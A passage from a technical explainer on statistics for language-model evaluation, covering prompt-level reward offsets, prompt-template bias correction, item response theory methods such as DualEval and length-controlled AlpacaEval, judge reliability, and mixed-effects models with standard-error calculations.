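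Even without such training, the offsets are partly predictable from the prompt. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a policy's average reward on a prompt before the policy answered it. They collected 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five policies, and scored them with three reward models trained on preference pairs. They fitted a linear formula to predict the average reward from an embedding of the prompt, a list of numbers that represents its content. On new prompts, the formula explained between 22 and 59 percent of the variation in average reward, depending on the policy and the reward model. It did less well within a single category of prompts, and in a few cases it was worse than guessing the category's average.

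Bradley–Terry training doesn't require any such pattern. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that reward models may learn one scale because their training data has many prompts with only a few responses to each, so a common scale helps them generalize. They also speculate that the pattern may arise because some responses, such as refusals, get low rewards whatever the prompt.

A predictable average can still be wrong. If a reward model gives lower scores to every response to a long prompt, a formula can fit that pattern as easily as it fits the fact that some questions are hard. In their main application, the researchers sent each prompt to the policy with the highest predicted reward, after allowing for cost, and this gave better responses for the money than any fixed choice of policy. But all the policies compared for a prompt share its offset, which cancels, so this result shows that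 the formulas capture differences between policies, not whether a score of 3 means the same thing on two prompts.

### Removing prompt-template bias in training

The strongest argument for removing score differences between prompts concerns policy training. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how a reward model can learn an offset for a whole format. Suppose every request for a technical article gets a technical article, and every request for an advertisement gets an advertisement. Bradley–Terry training then compares articles only with articles and advertisements only with advertisements, so the reward model can give all articles a large bonus without increasing the training loss.

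If the bonus goes with the format, a policy that answers a request for an advertisement with an article can outscore one that writes a proper advertisement, and further training will push the policy toward writing articles. In one example, a prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and an ordinary reward model gave a technical article −3.01 and an advertisement −3.15. In another example, about stargazing, the same model ranked the technical article last of five formats, so the bonus did not decide every case.

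To correct this, Wang and colleagues give the reward model a second output, $C(x)$, which it computes from the prompt before reading the response. Reward model training adds a penalty for the distance between $C(x)$ and the scores of the two responses, and policy training uses $r(x,y)-C(x)$ as the reward. With the corrected model, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76.

Subtraction can't have caused that reversal, because both responses answer the same prompt and lose the same $C(x)$. The change must have come from training with the penalty, which can be written as

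$$(r_c-C)^2+(r_r-C)^2 = 2(\bar r-C)^2+\tfrac12(r_c-r_r)^2,$$

where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and $\bar r$ is their mean. The first term teaches $C$ to predict the average score. The second shrinks the gap between the two responses, including gaps that reflect real differences in quality. This may be why the method makes reward models less accurate, a cost that Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

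The correction had mixed results. On a reward model benchmark, it lowered the score on ordinary chat from 89.7 to 74.0 and on difficult chat from 41.9 to 34.4, but raised the scores for safety and reasoning. When the researchers used the reward models to train Llama-2-7b, the correction raised the policy's score on DROP, a reading test, from 29.5 to 31.6 compared with ordinary training, made no difference on MMLU, and lowered its MT-bench rating from 3.09 to 2.98. A version that also corrected for response length raised the MT-bench rating to 3.67, but because it combined the two corrections, the gain isn't clear evidence for the prompt correction.

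None of this conflicts with the Poolwise results. When a policy trains on a fixed set of prompts, subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt doesn't change which policy earns the most reward, though it can make the updates less noisy. The same subtraction removes information that a filter uses when it compares responses to different prompts. And if the offset has become tied to a format, centering the finished scores can't remove it from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The developer would have to change the training, for example by including pairs in which one response has the wrong format.

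### What to do for each use

For best-of-n selection, the evaluator can leave the offsets in the scores, since they never affect the choice, but must remove them when testing the judge. The useful measures are the within-prompt correlation, the tie rate and the share of the possible improvement captured, all on candidates as similar to each other as the real ones will be. Landesberg estimates that a judge choosing among four candidates needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4 to capture half of the possible improvement, which fits the results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. The estimate for weak judges, 25 percent at a correlation of 0.17, looks too high, since the main judge captured only 21 percent at 0.27.

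Raw and centered averages give the same ranking when all the policies answered the same prompts. If they answered different prompts, centering is worth trying even when people agree that some prompts get better responses. The aim is to credit each policy for its own work, and an easy set of prompts gives a policy an unfair advantage whether or not the scores exaggerate it. The benefit may be small when the sets are similar. In the Poolwise test with four mixes of prompts, centering changed the ranking's agreement with a language model judge by at most 0.10 in Kendall correlation, and chance could explain all of the changes.

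When a developer filters data, real differences between prompts are part of what they want to select for, and the evidence favours starting with raw scores. If the developer instead wants every prompt represented, they can keep the best response or two to each prompt, and the offset then has no effect. A fixed threshold needs more care than a fixed percentage because it can keep a different share of each dataset. Thresholds that kept 30 percent of one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35 percent of the other half, but for five of the six reward models they kept 46 to 60 percent of HelpSteer2.

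A developer can compare raw and centered scores on the actual pool by having people rate a sample of the responses that only one method selects. Suppose each method selects 3,000 responses from a pool of 10,000, and each selection includes 900 responses that the other doesn't. People could rate 200 random responses from each group of 900, one at a time and in mixed order so that they don't grade responses to the same prompt against each other. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, the difference between the two groups' average ratings has a standard error of about 0.1. On HelpSteer, that difference was between 0.29 and 0.66 points, which a sample of this size would detect in most cases.

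## Estimating difficulty and discrimination with item response theory

A prompt's average score depends on which policies wrote the reference responses, so a prompt can look easy just because strong policies answered it. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, tries to separate question difficulty from test-taker ability by estimating both together. It also estimates how sharply each question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, which an average can't show. When evaluators apply it to language models, the policies are the test-takers and the prompts are the questions.

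### The two-parameter model

The most common version sets the chance that policy $m$ answers prompt $x$ correctly at

$$p_{mx} = \sigma\big(a_x(\theta_m - b_x)\big).$$

The policy's ability is $\theta_m$ and the prompt's difficulty is $b_x$. Both are on the same scale, and a policy whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, $a_x$, sets how quickly that chance rises as ability passes the difficulty. The table shows the chance for a prompt with a difficulty of 0.

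| Ability | Discrimination 0.5 | Discrimination 1 | Discrimination 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 95% |

A correct answer is good evidence that the policy's ability is above 0 if the question's discrimination is 3, but weak evidence if it is 0.5, as it might be for a badly worded question. The Rasch model is a simpler version that gives every question the same discrimination.

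The scale is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every discrimination. Evaluators therefore have to fix the scale, for example by giving the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

### What pairwise votes cannot reveal

With a discrimination of 1, the formula becomes $\sigma(\theta_m-b_x)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the prompt as the policy's opponent. A correct answer is a win for the policy and a wrong answer is a loss. Correctness labels therefore measure policies against prompts, but preference votes only measure policies against each other. Suppose each response has a Bradley–Terry score of $a_x(\theta_m-b_x)$. Then

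$$P(i \text{ beats } j \text{ on } x) = \sigma\big(a_x(\theta_i-b_x)-a_x(\theta_j-b_x)\big) = \sigma\big(a_x(\theta_i-\theta_j)\big).$$

The difficulty cancels, just as the offset $c(x)$ did in reward model training. If two policies have abilities of 1 and 0 and the discrimination is 1, the stronger one wins 73 percent of the votes whether the difficulty is −3 or 4, so we can't tell how hard a prompt is from votes, however many we collect. We can still estimate the discrimination, or how well a prompt separates policies, because it doesn't cancel. If the stronger policy wins 95 percent of the votes on another prompt, that prompt has a discrimination of about 3.

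To estimate difficulty, an evaluator needs to compare responses with a standard that stays the same across prompts. Correctness labels provide such a standard, as do ratings, if a 7 means the same thing on every prompt, and "both bad" votes, which one version of Prompt-to-Leaderboard uses. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) uses grading criteria that apply to many search queries, treating documents as the test-takers and the criteria as the questions. Pairwise comparisons still determine the order of the documents for each query, while the shared criteria set the scale and offset of their scores.

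### The instruction term in length-controlled AlpacaEval

One well-known preference evaluation already has a difficulty term. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to correct the judge's preference for long responses. They asked what a policy's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's. To estimate this, they modelled the chance that policy $m$ beats baseline $b$ on prompt $x$ as

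$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta_{mx}}{\text{sd}(\Delta)}\Big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

The first term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the policy's general advantage over the baseline.

The second term is the effect of length. $\Delta_{mx}$ is the policy's response length minus the baseline's, and dividing by the standard deviation puts the differences on a common scale. The tanh function flattens for large values, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 extra words changes the term much less than the first few hundred do. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts for this policy.

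In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is a number for the prompt, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ is how much the policy's results depend on it. (This $\gamma_x$ is unrelated to the prompt-by-model interaction $\gamma_{mx}$.)

Suppose a policy has a general advantage of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 1. Suppose also that its response to a prompt with $\gamma_x=0$ is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, so the length term is 0.76. The predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(0.36)$, or 59 percent. Setting the length term to zero gives a corrected chance of $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40 percent. If $\gamma_x$ were 1 and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ were 0.5, the corrected chance would be $\sigma(0.1)$, or 52 percent. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these corrected chances over all 805 prompts.

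Dubois and colleagues first estimated $\gamma_x$ by fitting one regression to all the policies on the leaderboard with $\psi_m-\psi_b$ fixed at 1, so that $\gamma_x$ raised or lowered every policy's log-odds on a prompt by the same amount. They then held $\gamma_x$ fixed and estimated the remaining parameters separately for each policy. Adding a policy to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the other policies' scores.

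Because every verdict compares a policy with the baseline, $\gamma_x$ is high when many policies beat the baseline on that prompt. It measures how hard the prompt is for the baseline compared with the other policies, which is the only kind of difficulty that pairwise verdicts can determine. A prompt on which every policy, including the baseline, does equally badly can therefore have a $\gamma_x$ close to zero.

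The formula also differs from the two-parameter model in having a slope for each policy instead of each prompt, so the ranking of two policies can vary between prompts. If C has a higher $\theta$ than B but a lower $\psi$, C can rank above B on prompts with a low $\gamma_x$ and below B on prompts with a high $\gamma_x$.

### Why the improvement came from the length correction

The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A bootstrap comparison gave a p-value of 0.07, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correction also made the benchmark harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9 to 51.6 percent.

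The instruction term can't take much of the credit for the higher correlation. Each policy has its own $\theta_m$, and the best-fitting value satisfies

$$\sum_x (y_{mx}-q_{mx}) = 0,$$

where $y_{mx}$ is the judge's verdict and $q_{mx}$ is the predicted chance of winning. The predictions therefore average exactly to the policy's ordinary win rate, with or without an instruction term. (The actual fit includes small penalties on large parameters, so this is only approximately true.) The win rate moves when the researchers set the length term to zero. The instruction term could still have had an indirect effect by improving the estimate of $\phi_m$, but they did not report a version without it. Two simpler length corrections with no difficulty term raised the correlation to 0.96 and 0.95.

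D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that the length correction needs both long and short responses from each policy. If a policy's responses are always longer than the baseline's, the regression can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. Suppose the length feature is about 0.76 on every prompt. A general advantage of −0.4 with a length coefficient of 1 then predicts the same verdicts as an advantage of 0.36 with a coefficient of 0. The verdicts therefore can't show whether the corrected win rate is 40 percent, as in the first case, or 59 percent, as in the second.

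The regression's penalty on large length coefficients favours the second answer, so a policy like this would tend to keep its advantage. Dubois and colleagues added the penalty for a different reason, to prevent gaming the metric by shortening answers. Without the penalty, cutting most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters raised its corrected win rate to 25.9 percent, although its ordinary win rate was 3.7 percent. With the penalty, the corrected rate was 12.2 percent.

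D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspected this problem in one of their experiments. A version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 7.0 points in length-controlled win rate while its responses became 1,883 characters longer on average. On two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of questions with known answers, its best gains were about 2.5 and 5 points. They didn't test the explanation, and a policy can improve at open-ended requests without answering more factual questions correctly. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23 to 29 percent when only the length limit in the instructions changed. Some of that difference may reflect quality, since a very short limit can force a model to leave out useful material.

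### How DualEval combines correct answers and preferences

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates difficulty by fitting correctness labels and preferences together. Its data include one response from each of 18 models to each of 2,100 prompts in four domains.

| Domain | Questions with answer keys | Open-ended Arena prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 300 | 300 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 200 |
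| Specialist knowledge | 300 | 300 |
| Everyday requests | 0 | 500 |

DualEval applies the two-parameter model directly to questions with answer keys. These come from benchmarks such as SWE-Bench, where models fix real software bugs, and AIME, a mathematics competition. For the Arena prompts, a reward model scores the responses, and DualEval turns the scores into preferences. It subtracts the domain's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of rewards in that domain to get a score $z$. The target preference between two responses is $\sigma(z_i-z_j)$, so a gap of one standard deviation becomes a 73 percent preference for the higher-scoring response.

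DualEval then predicts that preference from each model's chance of success:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j \text{ on } x) = \sigma\big(\gamma(p_{ix}-p_{jx})\big), \qquad p_{ix}=\sigma\big(a_x(\theta_i-b_x)\big).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a single number that sets how strongly a gap in success affects preference. The fit estimates it, with a penalty that pulls it toward 4. The table shows the predictions for two models with abilities of 1 and 0 when discrimination is 1 and $\gamma=4$.

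| Difficulty | Stronger model succeeds | Weaker model succeeds | Stronger model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 73% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 1.8% | 53% |

At a difficulty of 0.5, the result is almost the same as in the plain Bradley–Terry model. Both models succeed on very easy prompts and fail on very hard ones, so in either case the formula predicts little preference between them. Difficulty no longer cancels, because the formula compares chances of success instead of the scores inside the sigmoid.

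Comparing only these two models still couldn't show whether a prompt with a 53 percent preference is very easy or very hard. Adding a third model with an ability of 4 would help, because the formula predicts that this model beats the one with ability 1 in 86 percent of comparisons if the difficulty is 4, but in only 52 percent if the difficulty is −3. This works only if real preferences follow the assumed formula. Two wedding toasts might both be good, but readers may still strongly prefer one. To fit that preference, DualEval would have to place the difficulty close to the models' abilities, so an easy prompt could look moderately hard.

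DualEval also uses "both bad" pairs, in which both responses have low rewards. For these, it adds the loss

$$-\log(1-p_{ix})-\log(1-p_{jx}),$$

which is small when both models probably fail. For the two models in the table, it is 0.07 at a difficulty of 4 and 7.07 at a difficulty of −3, so such pairs push the estimated difficulty up.

The fit minimizes the sum of the average log loss on the correctness labels, the average log loss on the preferences, 0.2 times the average "both bad" loss, and the penalties on extreme parameters. Apart from the weights and penalties, this amounts to finding the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed results most likely. Only the models' abilities connect the two kinds of prompts. An Arena prompt has no correctness labels, so its difficulty comes entirely from the reward model's scores.

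Those difficulties therefore depend on the reward model's arbitrary offsets. If the reward model gives low scores to every response to long prompts, many pairs of those responses will count as "both bad" and the prompts will look hard. The cutoff is also relative, because DualEval sets it so that the better response falls below it in 15 percent of all pairs in a domain, even if the models answer every prompt well. DualEval excludes pairs with nearly equal rewards from the fit.

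When Li, Huang and colleagues removed the "both bad" loss in the coding domain, the fit's accuracy at predicting the preferred response in held-out pairs fell only from 77.8 to 77.1 percent. But the chance that the fit ranked a random "both bad" pair below a random other pair fell from 90 to 62 percent. An evaluator who only checked how well the fit predicted winners would hardly notice that the difficulties had become unreliable.

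### What happened when the reward model changed

Overall, the fit matched 88 to 92 percent of the correctness labels and 68 to 81 percent of the clear preferences. Li, Huang and colleagues then compared its rankings for coding, mathematics and expert prompts with Arena's public rankings, which come from human votes. They ran the comparison with two reward models: Arena's own, trained on more than five million human preferences, and a smaller public model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. On coding prompts, Arena's reward model agreed with the human choice 74 percent of the time, and the Skywork model 57 percent.

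| Data used for the ranking | Coding | Mathematics | Specialist knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness labels only | 0.763 | 0.682 | 0.701 |
| Preferences only, Arena's reward model | 0.851 | 0.860 | 0.874 |
| Preferences only, public reward model | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.247 |
| DualEval, Arena's reward model | 0.845 | 0.703 | 0.833 |
| DualEval, public reward model | 0.789 | 0.692 | 0.657 |

With the better reward model, preferences alone predicted the human ranking best in all three domains. Adding the correctness labels made the prediction worse, and much worse in mathematics. DualEval is meant to produce a ranking that reflects both kinds of evidence, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But an evaluator who has a good reward model and only wants to know what people prefer would do better without the labels.

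With the weaker reward model, the preference-only rankings became poor, while DualEval's changed much less. For coding, the preference-only rankings from the two reward models had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.96 for DualEval's. The correlations were 0.62 and 0.99 in mathematics, and 0.35 and 0.84 in specialist knowledge.

The correctness labels explain most of this stability. With the public reward model, DualEval's rankings correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 with a ranking from the labels alone, so the reward model's bad preferences had little influence. The preferences also added almost nothing useful, since DualEval's rankings predicted the human rankings only slightly better than the labels alone in two domains and slightly worse in the third.

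For everyday requests, which had no correctness labels, DualEval's rankings from the two reward models correlated at only 0.25, yet this domain had the narrowest confidence intervals of the four. Li, Huang and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling prompts, so they show how much the ranking would vary with other prompts, but not with another reward model. Narrow intervals therefore don't show that a ranking is right, and an evaluator without correctness labels should repeat the analysis with a second reward model.

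### Fisher information and shorter evaluations

Fitted difficulties and discriminations can also show which prompts are worth running. Fisher information measures how much a response tells an evaluator about a policy's ability. In the two-parameter model, it is

$$I_{mx} = a_x^2\,p_{mx}(1-p_{mx}).$$

A prompt provides the most information when the policy has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly, because the result is then hardest to predict. The information also grows with the square of the prompt's discrimination. With a discrimination of 1, a prompt provides 0.25 units of information at a 50 percent chance of a correct answer, but only 0.018 at 98.2 percent.

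The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred prompts of the first kind give a standard error of 0.2, and an evaluator would need about 1,400 of the second kind to get the same standard error.

For the Arena prompts, Li, Huang and colleagues calculate how sensitive the predicted preference is to each model's ability. When two models have abilities of 0 and 1, a prompt with a difficulty of 0.5 provides about 37 times as much information as one with a difficulty of −3 or 4. They illustrate the estimates with four coding questions.

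| Question | Models that solved it | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone XOR | 5 of 18 | 0.36 | 72.7 |
| Unique 3-Digit Even Numbers | 16 of 18 | −0.48 | 31.2 |
| Min of Restricted Sum | 0 of 18 | 1.57 | 4.4 |
| Left insertion point | 18 of 18 | −1.44 | 5.0 |

The first question separates the strongest models from the rest, and the second separates the two weakest from the rest. The other two questions don't help rank these 18 models.

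Li, Huang and colleagues ranked the prompts in each domain by information, kept the top 10 percent and estimated the models' abilities again. In all three domains that had correctness labels, the new rankings had correlations of at least 0.95 with the rankings from the full set. For mathematics, 40 prompts produced nearly the same ranking as 400. Keeping the top 30 percent gave correlations of at least 0.99. Choosing prompts by discrimination alone worked almost as well, while choosing those with difficulties near the typical model's ability was less reliable.

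This shows that much of the data was redundant for ranking those 18 models, but it doesn't show that the same prompts would work for ranking new models. The researchers chose the prompts using the 18 models' results, kept the difficulties and discriminations from the full data, and tested the selection on the same models. Some prompts may have scored highly because their results happened to match the overall ranking. A stricter test would estimate the prompt parameters from 12 models and use the shorter set to rank the other six.

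The shorter set also has a different mix of prompts. If most of the informative prompts are hard, the short evaluation could favour B over C even if most of the users' prompts are easy. An evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing the most informative prompts within each category and keeping each category's target share.

### Is one ability enough?

The two-parameter model gives each policy a single ability. On any prompt with positive discrimination, the policy with the higher ability has the higher chance of success. The model therefore can't describe B and C, since C does better on easy prompts and B does better on hard ones.

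One number might be enough for real language models. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that a single ability may dominate because all these models first learn to predict internet text. *Zipbench* (2026) tested 20 models on each of four benchmarks and found that one ordering of the questions by difficulty fitted all the models. Each model usually solved the questions below some difficulty level and failed those above it.

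But the models in that test covered a wide range of ability. When one model is much better than another, it will usually win on nearly every kind of question, so a single ability score fits the results well. The assumption of a single ability matters more when models are close competitors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that questions can have a high average correlation even when they test several separate skills. It also notes that a question may correlate poorly with the total score because it tests something different, so deleting such questions can narrow what a benchmark measures.

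The DualEval data contain clear examples of separate skills. On Arena's public leaderboards, GPT-5.5 was 4th in mathematics and 29th in coding, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 28th in mathematics and 11th in coding. DualEval allows for this by fitting each domain separately, but rankings also differ within domains. In mathematics, the rankings from correctness labels and from preferences had a correlation of only 0.57. People may care about how clearly a model explains a solution, which an answer key doesn't measure. The combined ability is a compromise between the two that depends on how much weight the fit gives each source.

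An evaluator can look for results that a single ability doesn't explain by computing

$$\frac{y_{mx}-p_{mx}}{\sqrt{p_{mx}(1-p_{mx})}},$$

where $y_{mx}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Llama 4 Maverick, the lowest-ranked model in its domain, correctly answered a specialized medical question on which DualEval gave it a 3 percent chance. The value was 5.4, meaning that the result was more than five standard deviations above the prediction. The model may have seen the question in training, guessed the right option or known that particular subject well.

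Li, Huang and colleagues also changed some wrong answers to correct ones to imitate leaked questions. An item response model fitted to the original data identified the changed results almost perfectly. The test was fairly easy because they changed results where weak models had failed hard questions. A strong model that had memorized a moderately hard question would be much harder to detect.

### Few models and a changing pool

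Educational tests often have thousands of students for each question, but an evaluation of language models may have thousands of questions and only a few dozen models, which makes difficulty hard to estimate precisely. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the precision of a question's parameters depends mainly on the number of test-takers. Adding questions improves estimates of ability but does little to improve the difficulty estimates for existing questions.

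Each question with an answer key has just 18 results, one per model, from which to estimate two parameters. If every model above some ability solves a question and every model below it fails, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite, and only the penalty on extreme values keeps the estimate finite. At Stone XOR's estimated discrimination of 72.7, a model's chance of success rises from 10 to 90 percent over an ability range of just 0.06. The typical standard error of a coding ability was 0.04, so the abilities aren't precise enough to support such a sharp threshold. When every model solves a question or every model fails it, the results put only a rough upper or lower limit on its difficulty.

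The models are also less varied than their number suggests, since 13 of the 18 came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If models from one developer tend to fail the same questions, six of them provide less evidence than six unrelated models would.

*CalibratedRubric* (2026) warns that the two-parameter model becomes unstable with about ten systems. The precautions it describes include using priors to pull uncertain estimates toward typical values and checking whether the simpler model with equal discriminations fits just as well. It also reports bootstrap intervals instead of relying on single estimates. For multiple-choice questions, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* uses the probability a language model gives each option, when available. This distinguishes a language model that gives the correct option 51 percent from one that gives it 99 percent,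 which would otherwise get the same mark.

Estimated difficulties also depend on which models are evaluated. DualEval sets the average ability in each domain to zero, so a difficulty of 0.5 means half a unit above the average model's ability. If the evaluator removes some weak models and the average rises by 0.4, the same prompt's difficulty becomes 0.1. The evaluator can measure this shift and correct for it by keeping several models in both versions of the evaluation.

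A shift correction isn't enough if the relative difficulty of prompts changes for newer models. A prompt that once separated strong models from weak ones may become useless when every model can answer it, and one that no older model could answer may become informative. Li, Huang and colleagues therefore recommend re-estimating the parameters as models improve. Treating prompts as random draws from a larger population can stabilize the estimates for individual prompts, but it doesn't remove their dependence on the pool.

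### Item response models of judges

Researchers also use item response theory to test judges. The responses become the test-takers, and their quality takes the place of ability. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven language model judges several versions of the same instructions, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They then fitted

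$$P(Y_{pj}\ge k) = \sigma\big(\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})\big),$$

where $Y_{pj}$ is the rating of response $j$ under version $p$ of the instructions. The response's quality, $\theta_j$, is the same for all versions. The discrimination $\alpha_p$ and the thresholds $\beta_{pk}$ can change with the wording, so the model can separate differences in quality from the effects of the instructions.

Choi and colleagues required a judge's measurements to vary by no more than 10 percent between versions, and at least 70 percent of the variation in estimated quality to reflect real differences rather than estimation error. No judge met both standards on every task, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o met both for helpfulness ratings on HelpSteer2. More detailed instructions generally made the judges less sensitive to wording. In tests on dialogue, changing from a three-point to a five-point scale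 raised reliability, but a seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

A judge can meet both standards and still be wrong. If it always prefers longer responses, small changes in wording may not affect its ratings, and the fitted quality estimates will partly reflect length. Cong and colleagues found a related problem with their news summaries. They fitted a version of the Rasch model, and its standard measure of reliability was 0.95 for the language models and 0.86 for the people. The larger number of language models probably accounts for some of that difference. Yet the two groups' quality estimates were only moderately correlated, so high reliability did not mean the language models agreed with people about which summaries were good.

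## Treating prompts as a random sample with mixed-effects models

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each prompt, but evaluators often only want to know whether one policy's lead would hold on other prompts of the same kind. They can use a mixed-effects model for this, which treats the prompts as a random sample from a population and estimates how much scores vary across that population.

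### Fixed and random effects

A fixed effect describes something the evaluator picked on purpose, such as a policy in the comparison, and the model estimates a separate value for each one. If the evaluator sampled it instead, as with prompts, the effect is random, and the model mainly estimates how widely the values spread. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine someone repeating the evaluation, who would test the same policies but could draw different prompts.

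Policies and prompts are crossed when every policy answers every prompt. A mixed-effects model can then distinguish a hard prompt, on which all the policies score badly, from a weak policy, which scores badly on most prompts.

Psychologists who study language have long faced this problem. Suppose researchers time 50 people as they recognize ten nouns and ten verbs, and the verbs take longer. Testing more people would measure the difference between these 20 words more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether verbs in general take longer. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that words, like people, vary, so researchers should treat both as random samples. Soon afterwards, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found by simulation that tests treating only people or only words as random could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended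 rate of false positives. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, credit Clark with changing the field's standards.

In a preference evaluation, prompts take the place of Clark's words. More responses and verdicts on the same 80 prompts make the result for those prompts more precise, but the result for other prompts remains uncertain. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of a study of 22 language models, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

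Treating prompts as fixed is sometimes the right choice. If a company wants a policy to write the same 40 standard letters every day, the prompts for those letters are the whole population of interest.

### The model for ratings and for votes

Suppose judge $j$ rates response $r$ from policy $m$ to prompt $x$. The model is

$$s_{mxjr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_x + \gamma_{mx} + u_j + \varepsilon_{mxjr}.$$

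This adds a term $u_j$ for the judge's strictness to the earlier sum of the parts of a score. The policy effects $\alpha_m$ are fixed. The prompt effects, interactions, judge effects and noise are random draws from mean-zero normal distributions, and the fit estimates a standard deviation for each. In lme4, a widely used R package, the formula is `score ~ policy + (1|prompt) + (1|prompt:policy) + (1|judge)`.

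For votes, the same idea gives a logistic model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } k) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i-\alpha_k+\gamma_{ix}-\gamma_{kx}+\kappa_{ij}-\kappa_{kj}+\lambda_j z\big).$$

Here $\kappa_{ij}$ is judge $j$'s specific preference for policy $i$. The last term accounts for response order, where $z$ is 1 if policy $i$'s response comes first and −1 if it comes second. The prompt effect cancels as before, and so does the judge's general strictness. The interactions remain, so a policy can still win on some prompts and lose on others.

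These interactions also pull the overall win rate toward 50 percent. If policy $i$ leads by 0.5 and there are no other effects, it wins 62 percent of the votes. If each policy's interactions have a standard deviation of 1, it still wins 62 percent on a typical prompt, but its average win rate over all prompts is 59 percent. Evaluators should therefore say which figure they are reporting.

Separating the interactions from noise takes repeated observations, as Barr (2013) notes for psychology experiments in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*. Repeated verdicts on the same response measure only the judge's inconsistency, so the evaluator has to collect new responses to include the policy's own variation.

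### How precise is the difference between two policies?

Suppose the standard deviation is 2.0 for the prompt effects, 0.6 for each policy's interactions, and 0.8 for the noise. One judge rates everything, so the judge's strictness cancels when we compare two policies.

If each policy answers its own 100 prompts, the variance of the difference between their averages is

$$\frac{2\,(2.0^2+0.6^2+0.8^2)}{100} = 0.10,$$

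and its square root, the standard error, is 0.316. If both policies answer the same 100 prompts, the prompt effects cancel and the standard error falls to 0.141. Collecting $R$ responses per prompt from each policy divides only the noise variance by $R$:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\left(0.6^2+\frac{0.8^2}{R}\right)},$$

where $N$ is the number of shared prompts.

| Design | Responses per policy | Standard error |
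|---|---|---|
| 100 separate prompts for each policy | 100 | 0.316 |
| 100 shared prompts | 100 | 0.141 |
| 100 shared prompts, five responses to each | 500 | 0.099 |
| 100 shared prompts, unlimited responses | Unlimited | 0.085 |
| 500 shared prompts | 500 | 0.063 |

If each policy answered its own set of prompts, it would need 500 to match the precision of 100 shared prompts. Extra responses to the shared prompts can't bring the standard error below 0.085, because they don't average out the policies' particular strengths on those prompts. A policy's 500 responses give more precision when spread over 500 prompts than over 100. Repeated responses make more sense when new prompts are expensive, for example when specialists have to write them.

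If the evaluation is only about these 100 prompts, the interactions are part of what is being estimated and no longer add uncertainty. The standard error with five responses per prompt is then 0.051. A lead of 0.15 would be about three standard errors from zero for these prompts but only 1.5 for new ones, so the policy is almost certainly better on these 100 prompts but might not be on another 100.

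### Paired and clustered standard errors

An evaluator can get some of these results without fitting a mixed-effects model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the formulas for language models, treating the questions in a test as draws from an unseen "super-population". For two models on the same questions, the evaluator takes the difference $d_x$ between their scores on each question and computes

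$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } d_x}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

In the example above, this gives 0.141. When two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of $\rho$, pairing multiplies the variance by $1-\rho$. The correlation in the example is 0.8, so pairing removes four fifths of the variance. With several responses per question, the evaluator first averages each model's scores on the question, so that every question still counts once.

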